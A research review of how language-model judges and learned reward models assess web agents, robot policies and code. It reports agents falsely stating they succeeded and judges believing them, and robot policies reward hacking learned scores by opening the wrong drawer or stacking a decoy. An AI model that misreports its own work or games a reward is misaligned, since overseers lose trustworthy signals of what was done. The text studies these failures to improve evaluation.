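Agents that operate websites and desktop programs leave a richer record than robots do, with screenshots, clicks, typed text and often the agent's own explanations, but their failures can still look like successes. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 expert-labelled attempts by web agents and tests 12 language-model judges on them. The best judge had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it judged successful were failures.

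In one typical false positive, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Another agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the statement as true.

The scripts that usually check these tasks had higher precision, 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of real successes. One script required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. If a script supplies the reference labels, some apparent errors by a judge may therefore be errors in the script.

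*CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) gave model judges only the final screenshot and compared their verdicts with benchmark scripts. GPT-4o agreed with the scripts on 91% of macOS tasks but only 71% of Windows tasks. A final screenshot is often not enough to tell whether a task succeeded, because the outcome may depend on a hidden setting or an earlier action.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, designed WebJudge, which lists a task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and then gives a verdict. It ignores the agent's closing answer, because such answers often contain invented claims. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, WebJudge using o4-mini matched human labels on 85.7% of attempts. A judge given only the final screenshot matched them on 79.5%, and one that relied on the closing answer on 78.7%. On AgentRewardBench, WebJudge's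 precision was 82.0%, but it rejected many real successes.

WebJudge did less well on a later set of human-labeled attempts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. WebJudge's kappa was 0.44 on one part of the set and 0.26 on the other, while the paper's new judge reached 0.64 and 0.58. As with robots, a judge can score better on its developers' own test.

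### Desktop judges in 2026

OSReward, from July 2026, is a broader test. It contains 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labeled each attempt, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges, which saw the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's thoughts and actions. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. It accepted 91.1% of the 440 successes and 11.1% of the 579 failures, so about 86% of the attempts it accepted were successes (its precision). If the agent had succeeded only 10% of the time, the same error rates would give a precision of about 48%.

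On 284 hard cases, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, the same score as always answering "failure". Across all judges and the full test, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. But in *StructAgent* (2026), a judge modelled on WebJudge made fewer wrong acceptances (7) than wrong rejections (14) across 150 attempts.

Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to judges relying on the agent's account more than on the screen. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions from the record lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while changing which screenshots the judge saw made almost no difference. Removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, so most of the drop came from removing the record of actions, which is legitimate evidence. The experiment shows that judges depend on text, but not how often false claims mislead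 them.

They also trained their own judges on nearly 100,000 examples, keeping only attempts on which several strong judges agreed. After training, a small Qwen model caught 58% of hard failures, up from 14%, but accepted only 66% of hard successes, down from 98%. Its balanced accuracy on the hard cases rose from 0.56 to 0.62. The trained model also remained competitive on benchmarks outside its training data, unlike the robot detectors in FailBench.

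Other near-misses involve finished work that doesn't match the request. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves carrying out pairs of closely related instructions, then swapped the instructions. In one example, the request is for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, colouring it correctly and exporting the file. When one Qwen model wasn't given the instructions, it judged 98.9% of the recordings successful, whether or not they matched the request.

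The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, had a balanced accuracy of 80.9% on the harder part of this test. It rejected 90.0% of the mismatches but accepted only 71.8% of the real successes. Without the tools, its balanced accuracy was 68.6%. Tools did not help every model, and one Qwen model's score fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. Unwanted side effects were the hardest type of failure to identify. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted an attempt that had posted a project update to the wrong channel, which reached all staff. The test does not cover agents that crash or get stuck, because every failure in it comes from a swapped instruction.

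On a computer, a judge can also use data that isn't visible on the screen. The judge in *WebRetriever* (2026) examines the requests that a web page sends, which can show whether a filter was applied. It agreed with human labels on 97.0% of Online-Mind2Web attempts by three agents, compared with 87.2% for the best version of WebJudge. It also used a newer language model, so the request data may not account for the whole improvement.

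*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the application itself before deciding what to check. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, it accepted 13.9% of failures, while a vision-language judge accepted 27.9%. Its precision was 80.3%, compared with 68.2% for the judge. The verifier gave no verdict on 22% of the attempts, which the test counted as rejections. It was right on 88.7% of the attempts it did decide.

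## Do robots trained on learned scores produce more near-misses?

Training can make a type of failure more common if the reward model rewards it. In the best-controlled experiments so far, robots trained on a learned score opened the wrong drawer or stacked the wrong cube more often, sometimes while their success rate also rose. There is less evidence that this training teaches robots to stop just short of completing a task.

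The problem is older than today's reward models. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with a reward model that learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's announcement describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators had trouble judging depth from a flat image, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help them. The people who supplied the labels were mistaken in that case, whereas in the recent cases below, a person or a simulator could easily detect the failure but the reward model still scored the attempt highly.

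### Learned scores can raise real success

Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward-8B on a real robot arm with two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling a drawer open. They started from a policy that rarely completed either task and trained it for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt and a single reward at the end of each attempt. The table shows success rates over 20 trials per task.

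| Source of the reward | Toy onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgment | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward produced most of the improvement that human judgment did, without anyone watching the attempts. On the drawer task, they differed by only two successes in 20 trials.

*Robometer* reports a similar gain. The general-purpose robot policy π0 succeeded 20% of the time at taking a bowl out of a tall dish rack and putting it on a cluttered table. After about 40 minutes of training on Robometer's scores, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 55% after training on scores from RoboReward-4B, the smaller RoboReward model.

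These success rates don't show which kinds of failure remained or whether any kind became more common. A policy whose success rate rises from 20% to 55% fails less often overall but could still produce more near-misses than before.

### Rewarding the wrong object and the dropped corn

The *Robometer* experiment also used each reward model to determine when the task was complete. The robot lost 1 point per step until the model marked the task complete, which ended the attempt. A false positive therefore counted as a success and also spared the robot the remaining penalties.

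*Robometer* gives the number of correct and incorrect acceptances during training:

| Reward model | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoboReward-4B | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

About 88% of the attempts that RoboReward accepted were failures. It often gave the top score of 5 when the robot had moved an object other than the bowl. The policy's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%, so such a rise is poor evidence that the rewards are accurate.

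The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which was built to score finished attempts. Here it was also used to decide when to end them, which probably gave it more chances to make errors. In addition, the comparison comes from the developers of its competitor.

In a second task, the robot had to put corn into a pot in the dish rack and then put the lid on. The untrained policy tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often gave this a 5, which moved the robot on to the lid. After training on RoboReward's scores, the policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer's scores, success rose to 70%. This is a plausible case of a reward model reinforcing a near-miss, but *Robometer* doesn't report how often the corn landed beside the pot before and after training, so the error may have been no more common after training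 than before.

### High scores without success

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested several reward models for reward hacking by comparing the scores the models gave policies with the policies' true success. Their own model, also called SOLE-R1, writes out its reasoning about the latest video frames and then estimates progress. Each policy started with random movements and had no demonstrations, so it depended entirely on the reward model.

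They measured "perceived success" as the highest progress estimate in an attempt and "true success" as the highest reward from the true check, and averaged both over attempts. If both were low, they blamed a reward too flat or noisy to learn from. If only perceived success was high, they called it reward hacking.

General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed mainly through reward hacking, while SOLE-R1's failures were more often due to weak rewards. Across 40 tasks, policies trained with SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. A single frame with a mistaken high score can raise perceived success for the whole attempt, which is a weakness of the measure.

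Schroeder and colleagues also trained a version of SOLE-R1 on only expert videos and simple reversals of them, with no realistic failures. Reward hacking increased substantially because this version overestimated progress in scenes that only looked close to the goal. The full model did this to a lesser degree, sometimes giving moderate scores when objects were near or aligned with their target but not in place.

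A clearer case of premature reward comes from a simulated task called Assemble-Nut, in which a robot has to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary vision-language model as the success detector. The model often classified an attempt as successful as soon as the robot had picked up the nut. During training, the policy collected more and more reward but did not complete the task in any of five runs.

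Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction that the detector receives. It starts with a few successful demonstrations and cuts each one off at every possible point, which produces many clips that stop before completion. A second model then proposes more precise instructions, and the software keeps a new instruction if it improves

$$\text{share of incomplete clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of complete clips accepted}.$$

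Because the weight is small, false positives lower the score far more than missed successes do. A detector that rejects everything also scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the developers repeat the search several times to avoid ending up with one.

On a task of putting a can in a bin, the detector accepted every complete clip with the original instruction, but also 26.1% of the incomplete ones. With the new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the complete clips and none of the incomplete ones. These figures come from the same demonstrations that the search used, so they probably overstate the improvement. But policies trained with the new instructions also succeeded more often, both in simulation and on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. Since only the instruction had changed, this is good evidence that accepting unfinished attempts had made the policies less successful.

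### Success and wrong-drawer openings can rise together

In Assemble-Nut, anyone who checked the true success rate would notice the problem. *CriticHack* (Luo et al., October 2026) studies a case in which the success rate improves and the problem is easy to miss.

The simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed but pulled the upper drawer further out. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts, with Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame as the reward.

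For comparison, Luo and colleagues ran the same training with a reward from the simulator, which was how far the middle drawer had opened as a share of the required 54 mm. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column counts every attempt that pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm, including successful ones.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures | All upper-drawer openings |
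|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose in every run with Robometer or RoboReward. With the simulator's reward, the average change was small enough to be chance.

The learned models caused the extra wrong-drawer failures by giving credit for moving the wrong drawer. Partial credit alone doesn't explain these failures, because the simulator's reward also gave partial credit, 0.5 for opening the middle drawer by 27 mm.

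The success rate also overstated how well Robometer worked. Over a larger set of eight runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that gain came from attempts that opened both drawers. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points with Robometer, compared with 10.8 with the simulator's reward.

Luo and colleagues then tested the policies, without further training, on a real robot arm in a physical copy of the simulated scene. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

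| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training on Robometer, the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer more often than it succeeded. Its results differed by 14.2 points from those of the policies trained on the simulator's reward, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

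Robometer's scores seem to depend on whether a drawer has opened, but not on which one. When Luo and colleagues rescored recordings with the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, and failures that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60.

This seems to conflict with Robometer's perfect record in the bowl task, possibly because the other objects on that table looked different from a bowl, while the drawers differ mainly in position. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the acceptance rule from the bowl task accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of successes.

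### Why both outcomes grow

This could happen without Robometer scoring the wrong drawer higher than the right one. On the starting policy's attempts, its average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. Both were well above the average of 0.32 over all attempts, which was low because most failures made little progress and scored low. Those low-scoring failures are also why its overall AUROC was high.

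To see why the average matters, suppose that training looks for a policy $\pi$ with high scores that stays close to the starting policy $\pi_0$. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the score of an attempt. The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of different attempts have changed, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for changing them. Now define a new policy that multiplies the probability of each attempt $\tau$ by the exponential of its score:

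$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only if $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy.

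When $\beta$ is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. For any type of outcome $c$, such as a wrong-drawer failure, the share of attempts with that outcome then changes by a factor of about

$$\frac{p_\beta(c)}{p_0(c)} \approx 1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta},$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the average score for that outcome and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the overall average. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

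The drawer figures can be put into the exact formula with one simplification, which is to give every attempt of a type the average score for that type. With $1/\beta = 2$, the shares change as follows:

| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Weight $e^{2r}$ | Share after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 3.6 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 3.4 | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 1.4 | 47% |

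Successes and wrong-drawer failures both replace ordinary failures. A binary reward from the true check would give wrong-drawer failures 0, which is below the average reward, so they would become less common.

Luo and colleagues made a similar calculation using the individual scores of all 512 attempts. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The actual increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The predictions are approximate because the formula only accounts for changes in how often the policy does things it already does, while real training also produces new behaviour. For one other reward, they predicted a 33-point rise in success, about twice the actual rise.

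### When stronger training lowers success

The averages matter when training changes the policy only a little. When $\beta$ is small, the exponential gives almost all the weight to the attempts with the highest scores. If a few wrong-drawer failures score 0.95 and no success scores above 0.9, those failures displace the successes once $\beta$ is small enough, even if successes score higher on average.

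Luo and colleagues saw near-misses increase in a more restricted experiment. They kept the policy fixed and trained only the choice among 24 random inputs, each of which tended to produce different movements. The policy had already had some training on learned rewards, and Robometer gave its wrong-drawer failures higher scores on average than its successes. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. With the true check as the reward, the same procedure produced 54 successes and one wrong-drawer failure.

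Someone watching the success rate would notice the problem only in this second situation. Training less would not solve the problem in the first. Luo and colleagues tested a series of runs at four stages, and both success and wrong-drawer failures had risen at every stage.

Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs across all the restricted experiments, which covered two tasks and two reward models. They didn't clearly increase in any of the six drawer runs with LIV, an older model that compares the final image with the instruction.

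### The same cubes in different positions

In the second task, which was to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy, the starting policy chose which object to stack mostly by position. When it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the red cube, so the relevant comparison is between the scores for those two outcomes rather than the overall average.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common only when the decoy was in the second position and nearly the same red as the correct cube. They made this prediction before training, since the rule needs only the starting policy's attempts.

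| Correct cube's position | Decoy | Score of wrong stacks | Score of correct stacks | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | Near-red | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the last row, the decoy was near-red in half the attempts and blue in the other half. Robometer gave blue stacks low scores, and the policy mostly chose the same position for both colours, so the first position scored better overall.

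The first two rows differ only in that the cubes have swapped places. The policy may just have learned to take the cube from the position that Robometer scored higher. A developer who tested only the second arrangement would see no wrong stacks and a success rate above 80%, and might conclude instead that Robometer could tell the cubes apart.

### Taking away credit for the wrong object

If a robot earns reward by moving the wrong object, one solution is to hide that movement from the reward model. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position. They left the robot and the named object where they were, re-rendered the images and gave them to the same Robometer model.

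In the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed, at 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's reward. On the real robot, the resulting policies had wrong-drawer failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original scores. In the cube arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

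Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved by more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had also nudged another drawer that far. After training with this rule, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

The method requires a simulator, and developers must specify which objects the instruction names. It also hides accidental damage, because a glass the robot knocks over would be upright again in the images Robometer scores.

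Another option is to train a success detector for the specific task. Luo and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to 384 attempts that the simulator had labeled as successes or failures. When training started from a second policy, using this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures, while using Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Multiplying the two scores worked no better than the classifier alone. For a single task with a few hundred reliable labels, a small detector may be a better reward than a large general-purpose model.

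### How much is known about stopping short?

*CriticHack* provides strong evidence about wrong-object failures, with repeated runs, a comparison with the true signal and a test on a real robot. But it covers only two tasks and doesn't measure how often robots stop just short of success. If the robot opens the middle drawer by 50 mm and leaves the upper one alone, the paper counts the attempt as an "other failure", the same as one in which nothing moved.

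The same formula predicts that these failures will at first become more common if they score above average. The increase could be temporary for a robot that has almost inserted a peg, because it may need only a small change to succeed. But a robot that is opening the upper drawer instead of the middle one gets no closer to success by pulling it further out.

A more accurate reward model would also help less here, because a high progress score for an almost-inserted peg may already be correct. The developer would have to change how the reward is calculated from the score, for example by using potential-based shaping.

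Direct evidence is limited. In Assemble-Nut, the detector accepted unfinished attempts and the policy never learned to finish, but Gumbsch and colleagues did not count how many attempts ended with the nut in the gripper. Lee and colleagues show that Gemini Robotics-ER gave a 5 to a robot still holding the toy above the towel. Training with that reward model barely improved the policy, but they don't report whether the trained robot held the toy above the towel more often.

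To test this, researchers could train a robot once with a learned score and once with the true check, and count the attempts that stop just short of success before and after each training run. For the drawer task, the simulator already records how far the middle drawer opens, so they could find these near-misses by grouping the "other failures" by that distance.

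## Is the share of tests passed a good reward for writing code?

It is easy to give code partial credit because a test suite contains many separate checks. In a programming contest, each test is an input with an expected output. The judge runs the program on every input, with a time limit, and the program solves the problem only if every output is right. A program that gets seven out of ten tests right has failed, but a developer could still give it a reward of 0.7.

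Suppose a problem has $K$ tests, and let $s_k(y)$ be 1 if program $y$ passes test $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The pass-rate reward is the share of tests that the program passes:

$$R_{\text{pass}}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y).$$

The binary reward is 1 only if that share is 100%:

$$R_{\text{bin}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R_{\text{pass}}(y) = 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

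The training software computes both by running the program, so no model has to estimate anything. A robot reward model can mislead a policy simply by misreading a video. The pass rate can't, which makes it a cleaner test of whether partial credit itself helps. (Tests can be wrong or too weak, but that affects the binary reward as well.)

Bug fixes need a slightly different measure. If 95 of a project's 100 tests already pass, an agent that does nothing has a pass rate of 95%. Developers can avoid this by counting only the fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the bug is fixed and should pass afterward. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gives the example of a patch that makes seven of ten such tests pass and scores 0.70 but leaves the issue unresolved.

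The share of tests passed can rise a lot while the agent completes hardly any more tasks. When Lewis changed the software that manages what a coding agent sees, the average share on 183 FeatureBench tasks rose from 10.5% to 19.6%, but completed tasks only rose from 2 to 3. On 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the share rose from 28% to 49% and completed tasks from 43 to 72. Lewis was evaluating agents, not training them, but the FeatureBench result suggests that a policy trained on this reward could earn much more of it without completing many more tasks.

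### Nine out of ten by the wrong method

Suppose the task is to print the smallest number of coins that make up an amount, given a list of coin values. One program always takes the largest coin that fits. This works for coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25, which nine of the ten tests use. In the last test, the amount is 6 and the coins are 1, 3 and 4. The program takes 4 + 1 + 1 and prints 3, but the right answer is 2 (3 + 3).

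A second program uses a correct method, which works out the best answer for every smaller amount first. But it prints "Result: 2" instead of "2", so it fails all ten tests.

The first program gets a pass-rate reward of 0.9 and the second gets 0. If the other 14 attempts in a group of 16 pass two tests each, the average reward is about 0.23, so the first program has an advantage of +0.67 and the second −0.23. Training then moves the policy towards the first program's wrong method and away from the second's right one, even though the second program only needs one word deleted and the first needs a new algorithm. With the binary reward, all 16 attempts would get 0 and the policy would learn nothing from them.

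### Faster at first, no better at the end

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three language models with each reward and kept all other settings the same. They used 3,521 Python problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench for training and 403 newer ones for testing. Each run had 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, or about 786,000 attempts per run.

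They trained all three models with GRPO and one of them also with RLOO. RLOO compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other 15 attempts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
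|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model at first learned faster from the pass rate than from the binary reward, but the lead later disappeared. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies small differences between failed attempts when few attempts succeed.

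Pass@16 was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower in all four comparisons when the reward was the pass rate. This is only weak evidence of harm, since Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs. In the first comparison, the policy trained on the binary reward solved 15 test problems that the policy trained on the pass rate missed, and missed 8 that the other solved. Chance could easily produce a split like that.

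The two DeepSeek policies either both solved or both failed 97% of the training problems. They both failed 774, although the pass rate should help most with problems that the policy can't yet solve. Each policy solved about half of the 97 problems on which their results differed.

Li and colleagues also tried two variants with the DeepSeek model and GRPO. Weighting harder tests more heavily gave a pass@1 of 40.4%. Using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward after that gave 40.6%, the same as the binary reward alone.

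### Why the extra credit did not help

Li and colleagues found that in groups where rewards differed, 47.2% of attempts had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. More than three quarters of those groups contained at least three different scores. They therefore ruled out one possible explanation, that the two rewards are nearly the same because programs tend to pass either every test or none.

They then looked at where the partial credit was pushing the policy. They took an early version of a policy in training and found 392 problems on which all 16 attempts failed but a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could write a correct solution. For each problem, they made one small update based on the 16 failures and measured how much more likely the policy became to write the correct solution $y_{\text{full}}$:

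$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}}) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_{\text{full}}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters before the update and $\theta'$ for those after it. The change was close to zero. When they added a reworded correct solution to the group, the same kind of update made the correct solution clearly more likely, whichever reward they used.

This is partly because individual attempts had opposing effects. In a random sample of 20 problems, many groups contained some attempts that pushed the policy towards the correct solution and others that pushed it away, and these effects largely cancelled out in the combined update.

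To find out what distinguished these attempts, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a failure as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and a small patch could plausibly fix it. They counted it as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a shortcut that worked only for the tests, or was too slow.

Of the 392 problems, 318 had both harmful and helpful failed attempts. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful attempt passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. One task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and then divided by each in turn. The product became so large that the program ran out of time, but only after passing 84% of the tests. Another program was closer to the correct solution but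 passed fewer tests because of a logical error.

On 57.4% of all 392 problems, at least one harmful attempt had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage, as in the coin example. This share ranged from 21.5% to 57.5% when the judge was given other instructions or was replaced with GPT-5.4. The share of problems where a harmful attempt scored best varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4%.

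These results are consistent with the lack of improvement, but Li and colleagues compared each program with only one correct solution per problem. Their measurements would count a program with a different algorithm as harmful, even though it may be on its way to another correct solution. The figures also imply that the best helpful attempt did at least as well as the best harmful one on most problems, so the pass rate is a noisy guide but doesn't usually point in the wrong direction.

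### Giving hard tests more weight

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRPO*, got better results from partial credit by changing how much each test counts. If a share $\rho_j$ of the attempts in a group pass test $j$, its initial weight is

$$w_j = e^{-2\rho_j}.$$

The method then divides each weight by roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so that a large set of easy tests can't outweigh one hard test.

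In the coin example, suppose that 90% of attempts pass each of the nine ordinary tests and 5% pass the tenth. The initial weights are 0.17 for each ordinary test and 0.90 for the tenth. The largest-coin program would get 90% of the maximum reward under the plain pass rate, 62% with these weights, and 15% after the division. The program with the wrong print format would still get nothing.

VeRPO also uses the binary outcome, adding an advantage computed from it to one computed from the weighted tests. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,400 problems, giving the model either one try per attempt or up to four, with the test results shown between tries. On average, VeRPO scored 1.26 points higher than the binary reward with one try and 3.13 higher with up to four.

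The next table shows the percentage of problems solved on three benchmarks with up to four tries.

| Reward | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Binary | 60.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Pass rate only | 59.5 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| Pass rate plus outcome | 61.2 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| VeRPO | 62.5 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

The plain pass rate did slightly worse than the binary reward on two of these benchmarks and slightly better on the third, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results. Adding the outcome helped on all three, and VeRPO's weights helped further. When used as the only reward, weighting tests by difficulty without the division did slightly better than the plain pass rate on all three, but it did worse once the outcome was added. The division, which corrects for large sets of easy tests, therefore seems to be important to the method.

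The 8.8-point gain on Codeforces overstates the effect of partial credit, because VeRPO also gives more reward for solving a problem in fewer tries and doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. A version with these two changes but no partial credit solved 34.7%, so about 3 of the 8.8 points came from these changes or from chance.

Partial credit may also be more useful with several tries because VeRPO scores each try separately. If the second program passes more of the difficult tests than the first in the same attempt, it earns the policy more credit. Most of the gain in Ma and colleagues' experiments with app-using agents also came from giving credit to the right turn.

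### When the policy never passes

The strongest evidence for partial credit comes from puzzles that a model can't solve at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted the old computer game Manufactoria, in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for it, so the model couldn't have seen solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

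The model learned nothing from the binary reward, as expected. With the pass rate as the reward, its average score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, and fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test. Sun and colleagues then tried using the pass rate only as a warm-up before switching to the binary reward. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved almost every puzzle.

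Even a 0.01% success rate can be enough because each step had 768 attempts, which gives about one success every 13 steps. The binary reward clearly separates these successes from the failures in their groups, while the pass rate also rewards programs that are stuck at a partial solution.

Warming up with partial credit does not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and no program passed every test. The model also learned to solve the original puzzles without partial credit, by training first on easier puzzles and then on a related family about matching patterns. Training on a family of similar difficulty about comparing numbers didn't help.

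Very small models can have an earlier problem, which is that their programs often don't run. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and found that even the pass rate was nearly always zero. They therefore gave credit for simpler achievements:

| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---:|
| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Is valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without crashing | 0.4 |
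| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes $k$ of $T$ tests | $0.6 + 0.4\,k/T$ |

The full reward also included a security check. On this scale, the coin program with the wrong print format does get some credit, scoring 0.6 compared with 0.96 for the one with the wrong method. But a program that only prints "0" also gets 0.6, so a policy could earn most of the reward without trying to solve the problem.

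Sijwali and Saha later tried the opposite order to Sun and colleagues in *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*, starting with the binary reward and then switching to partial credit. On 100 problems, 63% of the resulting model's programs were valid Python, compared with 27% when they used partial credit from the start. Only 9% of the programs passed even one test. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to write programs that run when trained on a schedule, but it provides little evidence about whether the programs become correct.

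### Why the results differ

The policy's starting point explains much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' models could already solve some of their training problems, so the binary reward gave a training signal. It gave none on Sun and colleagues' puzzles, because the policy couldn't solve any of them at the start. This would also explain why switching from the pass rate to the binary reward made such a difference on the puzzles and none on the contest problems.

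However, partial credit didn't help on the 774 contest problems that neither policy solved. One likely reason is that contest problems are more varied. Sun and colleagues' 742 training puzzles all need much the same strategy, so a success on one helps with the rest. Contest problems need many different algorithms, and Li and colleagues' policies saw each problem only about 14 times.

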